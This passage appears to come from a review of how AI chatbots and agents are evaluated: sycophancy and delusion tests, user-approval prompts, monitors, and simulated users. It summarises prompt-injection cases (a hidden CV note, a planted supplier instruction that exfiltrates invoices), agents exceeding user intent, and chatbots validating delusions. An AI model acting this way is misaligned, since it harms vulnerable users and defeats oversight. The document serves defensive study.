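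A replay can't show how a conversation would have gone with a different chatbot. GPT-5.4 had to continue from replies that GPT-4o had written, and might never have reached that point by itself. A good reply couldn't calm the user either, because the user's next message was already fixed. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) describes a test with a similar limit, in which fifteen models received the same 30 messages from a fictional man sliding towards psychosis, whatever they replied. SIM-VAIL and *Lost in Delusion* let the conversation change direction, but the user is simulated. Developers can use simulations to look for harmful patterns and replays to check whether a new model repeats known ones. Neither measures how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose or created difficult conversations.

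### What happens to users over several weeks

These tests measure what chatbots write, so they too can be criticized for not measuring the effects on users. A few experiments have followed real users. The one closest to the GPT-4o case, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

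By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral chatbot. They did not spend less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, but because people were assigned to the chatbots at random, it is good evidence that sycophancy can affect how people feel about their relationships. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so a product that remembers its users might have a different effect.

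In a separate study by the same researchers, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 per cent preferred the sycophantic one. Users had shown much the same preference in OpenAI's A/B test.

The evidence on chatbot use in general is mixed. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use GPT-4o for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use, and the study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

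*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. Their emotional state and wider well-being did not measurably change. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked other people for help instead. Chatbot use may therefore have increased loneliness by replacing small everyday contacts, which can happen even if the chatbot never flatters anyone.

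Chatbots can also help. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial at several institutions in which Flourish, an app built to support well-being, improved users' positive emotions and sense of belonging. But averages can hide serious effects on a few people. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

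### Whether chatbots cause psychosis

None of these tests or experiments shows that a chatbot has made anyone mentally ill. The evidence on illness comes from medical records and individual reports. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at one American medical centre. They found 28 whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and to have triggered new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy.

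Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode. People may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot's agreement at that stage, or they may turn to a chatbot because unusual beliefs have begun to preoccupy them. The records don't contain enough information to distinguish these explanations. The count of 28 depends on whether clinicians asked about chatbots and wrote down the answer.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that affected people and their relatives sent to a support group. Clinicians identified delusions in 102 of them, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Four reports described a death by suicide. In most reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o at the start of that period but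 withdrew it within days, so the update alone can't explain six months of cases. Morrin and colleagues warn that people chose to send in these reports and nobody verified them, so they can't show how common the harm is or what caused it.

Individual cases have the same weakness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors thought the chatbot had contributed to the patient's deterioration but was not the main cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that such cases can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

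An experiment could in principle settle the question, but researchers can't ethically assign people prone to psychosis to a chatbot that confirms their delusions. In the general population, severe cases are too rare for trials of the usual size. Bergson and colleagues quote OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of users in a given week show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, whatever its cause. At that rate, a study with 1,364 participants would include about one such person in any week. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs.

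Developers can count a chatbot's endorsement of a delusion as a failure without waiting for those studies. As Aquilina and colleagues point out, clinical guidance already advises professionals to acknowledge a patient's distress without agreeing with the delusion, and a chatbot that people consult in distress can reasonably be held to the same rule.

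## When the user must approve what an agent does

Because an agent can send or delete files by itself, many products make it get the user's permission first. This safeguard works only if the user notices a bad request, which often comes after dozens of harmless ones.

### How approval works

The user gives the agent a task, and the agent reads whatever the task requires, including material from strangers that may contain a prompt injection. Before the agent changes anything or sends anything out, the software around the model displays the proposed action and waits for the user to allow or deny it.

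Products differ in when they require the user's approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of restriction in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

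*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they did not ask for approval consistently. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action its permission settings covered. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but an automated reviewer sometimes gave the approval without telling the user.

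### How both parts can pass and the whole can fail

Suppose a developer asks an agent to build a program that uses a third-party component, and an attacker has tampered with the component. The agent asks to run the standard build command. The developer approves, and a script hidden in the component reads the private key the developer uses to log in to other machines.

This example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). The agent chose the right command and asked before running it, so it would pass a test of the model alone. The approval screen displayed the exact command and waited for an answer, so it would also pass a test on its own. The key was still exposed, even though the developer made a reasonable decision based on the available information.

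Existing tests are likely to miss such failures. Zhong and colleagues note that the usual benchmarks for agents bypass approval prompts, so no person, real or simulated, takes part in the decision. Testing the approval screen by itself includes a person but leaves out the rest of the job. A participant with nothing else to do may easily reject a single suspicious request that a user halfway through a long job may approve.

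### What phishing tests already measure

Security teams have long tested people as well as systems. In a phishing test, an employer sends staff harmless imitations of scam emails and counts how many people are fooled. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long programme that sent more than 13,000 such emails, starting before any training to establish a baseline. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment that covered all 25,579 email users at a South African institution. The employees were doing their ordinary jobs, so the results reflect how much attention they normally pay to email.

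*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test Anthropic ran of approval prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code. The 1,053 paid testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click through them.

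Testing whether users approve a planted unsafe command is more informative than measuring their approval rate. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which could be sensible if nearly all the requests are safe. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing AI-written code approved more of it over time, while their comments fell by 28 per cent. They may have learned that the code was good, or they may have stopped looking closely. The paper favours the second explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but it can't rule out the first.

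Phishing tests are an imperfect model for agents because the user has a different relationship with the source. A phishing email arrives uninvited, and employees know to be suspicious of strangers. An agent is a helper the user has chosen, and its request comes in the middle of work the user wants finished. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift from asking "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?"

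### Deception through a trusted agent

Li and colleagues studied people using an agent that an attacker had already compromised. They recruited 303 adults online, most of whom had degrees and used AI often. Each participant completed three of nine tasks with a working agent and realistic materials, such as an inbox or a set of job applications. In one task, a hidden note in an applicant's CV changed the agent's ranking of the candidates. In another, a tampered tool made an AI travel agent overstate a competitor's price.

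The researchers encouraged participants to concentrate on the task and did not mention attacks. Afterwards they asked participants whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Participants who had seen only a general notice at the start noticed something 8.6 per cent of the time and correctly described the attack 2.7 per cent of the time. Before the tasks, 75.9 per cent of participants had said that they often check an AI's work.

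The paper presents these rates as shares of participants, but they are probably shares of tasks, because it gives an overall rate of 14.1 per cent but counts 85 participants, or 28 per cent, as having noticed an attack. The rates also measure awareness rather than approval. A participant who accepted a biased ranking had not necessarily clicked "allow" on anything, and some of the attacks left few visible signs.

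From participants' comments, Li and colleagues identified six ways in which attention failed:

- People concentrated so hard on the task that they missed warnings. Only 24 per cent noticed the opening notice.
- They checked the first few results and trusted the rest.
- They recognised a risk but ignored it because the agent was useful.
- They took security warnings as a sign of a well-made system and trusted it more.
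- They assumed that an agent that did its job well must also be safe.
- They became less careful after good experiences.

Technical knowledge gave no visible protection. With the opening notice, IT professionals noticed something 6.8 per cent of the time and other participants 9.6 per cent, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In one task, where the agent recommended a malicious software package, no professional noticed, compared with 8.1 per cent of the others. Li and colleagues suggest that experts may do worse because they check the quality of the result and take the process for granted.

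### Which warnings helped

Some participants saw a small reminder beside each of the agent's replies, and others got an alert that stopped their work when the output was suspicious. The noticing rate was 20.0 per cent with the reminder and 25.0 per cent with the alert. With the alert, 17.2 per cent correctly identified the attack.

The alert helped most when the output was easy to check. The share of participants who noticed the problem rose from 6.3 to 40 per cent for a badly written cover letter, but only from 9.3 to 15 per cent for the email task, where they had more to examine. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt people and make the problem quick to verify.

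The evidence for that advice is limited. The paper gives two incompatible sets of group sizes, one with about 100 people per warning and another with 183, 60 and 60. Every task contained an attack, so the study can't show how often the alert would make people suspicious of a sound result. Some participants may have said that something was unusual only because they had seen an alert. Such an alert also requires software that has already recognised suspicious output, and that software could often block the action instead. Participants who missed an attack often trusted the agent more afterwards if they had seen reminders or alerts.

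### Approvals behind damaged files

User approval matters even when nobody is attacking the agent. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage. Prompt injection was a cause in only 21. In 130, the agent did something the user had not intended, such as deleting files it was supposed to archive.

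How users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the agent's actions went through automatically, typically because the user had switched on a mode that allows everything, which developers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to make a judgement. A few reports involved both. In one case, the agent asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so reading the prompt more carefully would not help.

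A clearer prompt might have helped in the 31 cases, but in the other 80 there was usually no prompt to read. Zhong and colleagues attribute automatic approval mainly to the number of prompts, which can run to hundreds in a session. Automatic approval is also common in ordinary use. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Only 47.7 per cent said they read them carefully, while 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. People probably overstate their own care, so the share who read requests carefully may be even lower.

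The 290 reports can't show how often approval fails, because people post about an agent that wiped a drive but seldom about a bad command they refused.

### A forbidden result from permitted steps

Even an attentive user can miss a violation that no single action reveals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor.

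| Step | What the agent does | Why the step looks acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the invoices | The task requires it |
| 2 | Follows an instruction planted in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv | The agent is allowed to create files |
| 3 | Asks to send report.csv to the auditor | The tool, the recipient and the file name are all in order |

If the user approves step 3, the agent sends the auditor exactly what the user wanted to keep private. The prompt at that step names a file but doesn't show the source of its contents. A full log would include that source, but to notice the problem, the user would have to connect step 2 with step 3 and remember the original restriction.

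Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that makes the connection. It records what the agent actually does and ignores the agent's own account. If the agent writes a file *z* using sources *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>k</sub>*, the monitor gives the file an ancestry *A* that includes the ancestry of every source:

*A*(*z*) ⊇ *A*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ *A*(*x<sub>k</sub>*)

Copying sensitive data into a new file therefore doesn't erase its origin. Legitimate totals also come from the invoices, so the monitor has to check how the agent made the file as well as which data it used. At step 3, the approval screen shows the exact words of the user's restriction, along with the fact that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and leaves the decision to the user.

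The researchers tested this screen against three others with 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
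| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came with the added information, which also more than doubled the time taken. The last two screens contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of stating the consequence. After statistical adjustment, the new screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it remains unclear whether the new screen helps. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

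Real users would probably do worse than the volunteers with all four screens. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, so they had good reason to stay alert. Someone who sees one unsafe request in a thousand may have stopped reading by the time it appears.

### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let users decide beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

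One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and asked the participant about the others, including all seven excessive ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of the excessive actions, 39.6 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent in the group with a model reviewer and 59.6 per cent in the group that decided everything. The adjusted gap between the rule-writers and the group that decided everything was 20.1 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.1 to 32.1. The gap between the rule-writers and the model-reviewer group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

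The rules seldom settled anything, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent the decision back to them during the day. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The tasks didn't require any private information, so "never" would have worked perfectly for it, but 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask". That choice was understandable, because they couldn't have known what the tasks would require.

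The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 to an average of 10.9. They saved about 13 seconds after counting the time users took to write them, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. A longer trial might show a real saving, since users would write the rules only once.

It isn't clear why the rule-writers approved more of what they saw. They were asked only about actions that their own rules had sent back to them, so the comparison is imperfect. Some of what Yan counts as overreach was also welcome. For example, all 31 rule-writers who were asked let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. But changed preferences or helpful extras can't fully explain the approvals. In 24 of the 56 cases where participants were asked about an action they had said before the simulation the agent should never take, they approved it. Participants in all three groups reported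 feeling highly in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well a permission system protects people.

### Better prompts or limits in software

Designers can try to help people make better decisions, or they can limit the agent in ways that work even when nobody is paying attention. One reason to use limits is that attackers can exploit reviewers' attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless summary.

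Hossain and colleagues also used their monitor as a gate that blocks actions without asking for approval. They tested it with two small models on 120 malicious runs each. The number of runs with an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. But the gate depends on good records. When the monitor had records of only part of what the agent did and blocked every uncertain case, the share of legitimate runs completed fell to 76.7 per cent.

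The gate had a far larger effect than rearranging the approval screen, though the two tests are not directly comparable. The gate started with a clear statement of what the user had forbidden, and the attacks were scripted.

Software can also make mistakes reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them, and asks before the agent opens sensitive files. They gave Claude Code eleven tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged files. In eight, the agent noticed the damage once it could see the changes, and undid it. In the other three, it considered the changes normal, but the originals were intact and the user could still reject the changes at the end. On routine tasks, the system prompted the user 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for ordinary Claude Code. This approach works well for files, but it can't undo a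 sent email or a leaked password, so actions like these still need to be limited beforehand.

Companies are also replacing the human reviewer with a model. In August 2026 Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its paid plans. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read, so neither can lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands they saw, while the reviewing model blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

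That comparison is strong evidence that an automated reviewer does better than a distracted person, even though Anthropic was testing its own product. Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded in auto mode, but this is weaker evidence of auto mode's value because only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average against the same models without it.

An automated reviewer also gives a weaker guarantee than a fixed limit. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of these misses, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, doesn't clearly authorise overwriting its history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes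 changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense when someone stops to study one important command, but the planted-command test gives little reason to rely on a person who is clicking through fifty commands.

Software limits should therefore come first wherever somebody can state the rule in advance, such as never sending raw invoices outside the company. Prompts are better kept for the few decisions that depend on what the user wants, and they should include the information needed to decide. But somebody has to choose the limits, and most of Yan's participants put off choosing. Product developers and employers will probably have to set sensible defaults. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 permission systems and found none that combined little work for the user, precise rules and enforcement that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. The commercial agents they examined mostly offered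 a choice between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that users could barely inspect or control.

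## Simulated users, human trials and field tests compared

Anthropic tested its approval prompts on people, while most tests of chatbots with delusional users had a language model play the user. A simulated user may not behave like the people it stands for, so in 2026 several groups checked this by giving the same tasks to simulated users and people.

### How a simulated user works

A simulated user is a language model told to play a person in conversation with the target system. Its instructions normally include a persona, a goal, some facts to hold back and a rule for stopping. To test a health chatbot, for example, a developer might write the part of a 58-year-old lorry driver who sends short messages and hates fuss. He wants to know whether his chest pain can wait until Monday. He doesn't mention that it spreads to his jaw unless the chatbot asks where else it hurts. He stops when he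 has decided what to do, or after 15 messages. A program passes messages between the two models, and a judge then scores the conversation.

Developers can also base a simulated user on a real person. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, used recorded sessions in which people worked with an agent on things like web apps and games. They turned each session into a profile of what the person wanted, the limits they set, how they wrote and what would satisfy them. The simulated user opens with the person's real first message, receives evidence of what the new agent has produced, and gives feedback until it ends the session or has sent 30 messages.

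Hidden facts are harder to write, because people often don't know what they are leaving out. *SimAI* (Li, Narang et al., 2026) represents a patient as a network of linked thoughts, feelings and behaviours. Up to 16 per cent of the links start hidden, and a question or remark during the conversation can reveal them. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and on average rated them more authentic than those from rival simulators. These ratings are evidence that the patients seem real to clinicians, but not that real patients would talk to a chatbot in the same way.

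Some simulated users are attackers. *HEV Generative Sandbox* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares accidental failures with provoked ones by running the same scenarios with an ordinary user, a user whose messages contain random changes, and an adversary.

Developers like simulated users because they can run thousands of conversations and repeat them after every product change. Simulation also avoids exposing vulnerable people to a chatbot that might harm them, which is why SIM-VAIL used it. The Oxford medical trial paid its participants only about £2,900 in all, so cost is a weaker reason to use simulation than it seems. However, that figure excludes the doctors' and researchers' time, and collecting the data took nearly eight weeks.

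### Customers played by people and by models

τ-bench is a benchmark for customer-service agents. Each task comes with instructions for a customer, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, along with a database and the company's rules. A language model normally plays the customer, and a program checks the database at the end. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer instead. Between them they covered all 165 tasks three times. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 different simulators, keeping GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

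The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent at best. It did worse with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following complex instructions.

The simulated customers also wrote differently:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
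|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A person asking for help with a return might give only a first name, while a simulated user often supplies the full name, email address, order number and date. When a conversation goes badly, people complain, but simulated users tend to politely try something else.

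To score a simulator on a measure like those in the table, the researchers used

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

where *M* is the simulator's figure and *H* is the figure for people. On polite wording, GPT-4o scores about 48. An overall index combines these scores with two others, for how well the simulator reproduces the agent's success rates with people and how closely its ratings of the agent match theirs. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, whereas groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Except among OpenAI's models, more capable models were not reliably better simulators.

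Automatic scoring has problems too. People judged the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures, and judged it partly successful or unsuccessful in 33 per cent of those the program passed. Either verdict can be wrong, because a customer can't see the database and may miss a wrong booking, while the program accepts only one final database state.

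The human participants were also playing a role. Someone following written instructions about a stranger's order can misread them, but real customers know what they bought. Part of the gap of up to 14 points may therefore come from the experiment itself. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of this in 45 failed τ-bench conversations with human participants and 45 with simulated users. The customer alone was responsible for 62.2 per cent of the failures when a person played the part and 40.0 per cent when a model did.

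### Differences between groups of users

Seshadri and colleagues also asked whether simulators represent some people better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most groups, and gave each person four of 18 τ-bench shopping tasks, always with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the 18 tasks, they had run the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks that never succeeded, three that succeeded once, and so on up to five.

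For each of these six difficulty levels, they compared the agent's success rate with people, *h<sub>i</sub>*, with its rate in the five simulated runs, *s<sub>i</sub>*. The calibration error is the average gap,

Σ<sub>i</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* |*h<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>i</sub>*|

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the share of people's attempts at that level. A simulator that predicted people's results perfectly would score zero.

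| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences in success between countries could be due to chance, but the difference between the two American groups was more robust. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 points. The gap in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, though one of the two groups at that age had only 22 people. Everyone in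 the first dialect group was White and everyone in the second was Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between them.

An average can hide these errors. The researchers' choice of tasks fixed the simulated success rate at 50 per cent, and the overall rate with American participants was close, at 45.2 per cent. But people succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks where the simulated customer had always failed, and only 39.0 per cent on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five.

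Selection probably explains some of this. A task may have failed five times partly through bad luck, and would then do better on a repeat even with the same simulated customer. This objection applies less to the comparison between dialects because both groups drew from the same tasks.

The choice of simulator also affects the result, so a developer could report an improvement without changing the agent. Across all 115 shopping tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

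### Simulated patients in the Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues repeated their medical trial with a language model as the patient. They gave it the whole scenario and the two questions, and let it consult one of the three chatbots until it answered. They ran ten conversations for each combination of scenario and chatbot, 300 in total.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with less than 34.5 per cent for real participants. The chatbots alone managed 94.9 per cent, so the simulation showed a serious drop in accuracy, but one little more than half as large as the real drop. Simulated patients chose the right service 57.3 per cent of the time, about the same as the chatbots alone, while real participants did so less than 44.2 per cent of the time.

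The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than another at choosing a service, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real scores. These estimates are rough because each chatbot had only ten scenarios, but all six were well below the 10 points expected from a perfect simulator, even after allowing for their margins of error.

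### What the simulators have in common

In these studies the simulated users were mostly too cooperative, too similar to one another and too quick to give information. A likely reason is that developers train chat models to be helpful and clear, and playing a vague or impatient customer goes against that training.

One of the main problems in the Oxford trial was that people left out symptoms. A simulated user who volunteers every symptom hides this problem, because a chatbot that never asks questions still receives them all. A comparison based on such users could therefore favour the wrong product.

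When simulated users behave the same way each time, results look more certain than they are. In the Oxford study, simulated patients either chose the right service all ten times or got it wrong all ten times in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, so ten conversations with such a patient are closer to one observation than to ten.

Developers can't correct for simulator bias by subtracting a fixed amount, because simulators don't always make a product look better than it is. The simulated customers in the four-country study made the hardest tasks look harder than they were for people, and SIM-VAIL's simulated users deliberately pushed chatbots towards failure.

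Rewriting simulated users' instructions has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated customers to be less polite reduced the error for some groups. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues used their findings to write a more realistic persona for GPT-5-mini, some of its habits became more like people's, but its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

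### Planting faults in a simulator

Researchers have developed several sets of measures for judging simulators, including the index from the 451-person study. In November 2026 Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested the measures themselves by damaging a simulator on purpose and checking whether its scores fell. They planted ten faults, one at a time. The damaged simulator would:

- approve broken work;
- favour one agent over the others;
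- reveal every requirement at the start;
- stop too early;
- pursue a different goal;
- drop the real user's limits;
- write in a contrasting style;
- change language after the first message;
- help to debug the work, which the real user had not done;
- stay critical whatever the agent did, because the real user had been unhappy with the original agent.

For each fault, the researchers compared damaged and undamaged conversations that started from the same session and used the same agent. They counted a fault as detected if at least one measure in a set fell reliably. Of four earlier sets, two detected six faults, one detected five, and the fourth, the index from the 451-person study, detected none. All four missed favouritism, even though it changed how the agents ranked. Some combined scores rose when the simulator accepted broken work.

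The researchers' own set of checks detected all ten. It tests whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as a reference ranking, whether as a group they behave like real users, and whether each one keeps the goal, limits and manner of the person it copies. The researchers then applied it to six simulators, using 351 real sessions in 23 languages. No simulator was best at everything, and the one that ranked agents most accurately was not the most faithful to real users.

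A perfect score is less surprising when the same people designed the faults and the measures. The earlier sets also came from different settings, so a zero in software projects doesn't make the index useless for customer service. The favouritism result is harder to dismiss. It suggests that SIM-VAIL was right to repeat its test with GPT-5 in place of Claude as user and judge, because standard checks on a simulator might not reveal a preference for related models.

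### One application, three kinds of test

A pilot at NIST put the same applications through scripted tests, red teaming and use by ordinary people. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application carried out up to three harmless tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals and planning trips. Each task stood in for something more serious. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that a chatbot that must not reveal a plot twist is a safe substitute for one that must not reveal dangerous biological information.

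In model testing, an engineer ran a short script. The script for the meal planner included a request for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for a vegetarian. Red teamers tried to make the application break its rules, for example by including an ingredient the user couldn't eat. Field testers planned a meal to suit their own diet and then filled in a questionnaire. Trained annotators also read conversations from all three kinds of test.

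NIST converted the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse, and took the highest of the three as the application's overall score. NIST (2025) published these examples:

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trips | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The applications can't be compared with one another because each did a different task, but the results for each application depend heavily on how it was tested. Scripted prompts alone would have made A look almost free of risk and C look much riskier than it did with people.

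In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) offer three possible explanations for C. Field testers may have missed problems that annotators saw in the scripted test, the application may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or the script may not resemble how people plan meals.

Differences in scoring are another possible cause. The model-testing score comes only from annotators, while the other two also include the testers' own opinions and annotators' answers to extra questions. Using NIST's detailed figures to average only the five questions that annotators answered at every level gives 0.72, 3.04 and 2.13 for A and 6.30, 3.41 and 2.84 for C, so the disagreement remains. For B, the averages are 2.29, 3.74 and 2.88, and field testing no longer looks the riskiest. B's high score in the field therefore came mainly from unhappy users and the extra questions.

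The samples are also small. The three examples rest on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated conversations, and they come without margins of error. Across the whole pilot, annotators answered "unable to determine" 111 of the 741 times they considered whether an application had broken its rules. NIST also waited until after the testing to decide which questions would count towards the score, which leaves room for choices that affect the result.

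The field testing was only partly a field test, because NIST chose the kind of task and the questionnaire asked people how likely they were to cook the meal, not whether they had cooked it. The pilot also had no comparison group planning meals without the application. It is good evidence that the three kinds of test can disagree, but it can't show which of them best predicts harm. In September 2026 NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual for organisations that want to run similar evaluations.

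### What each method can show

A developer whose product is already in use has another source of evidence, the logs of real conversations.

| | Simulated users | Randomised trial with people | Field test | Conversation logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Limited; users are too cooperative and alike | Real people, but often with invented problems | High; people bring their own problems | High for what people write; no record of what they do next |
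| Cost | Low per conversation | Moderate | High; needs a working product and follow-up | Low to collect, high to review |
| Control | High | High | Low | None |
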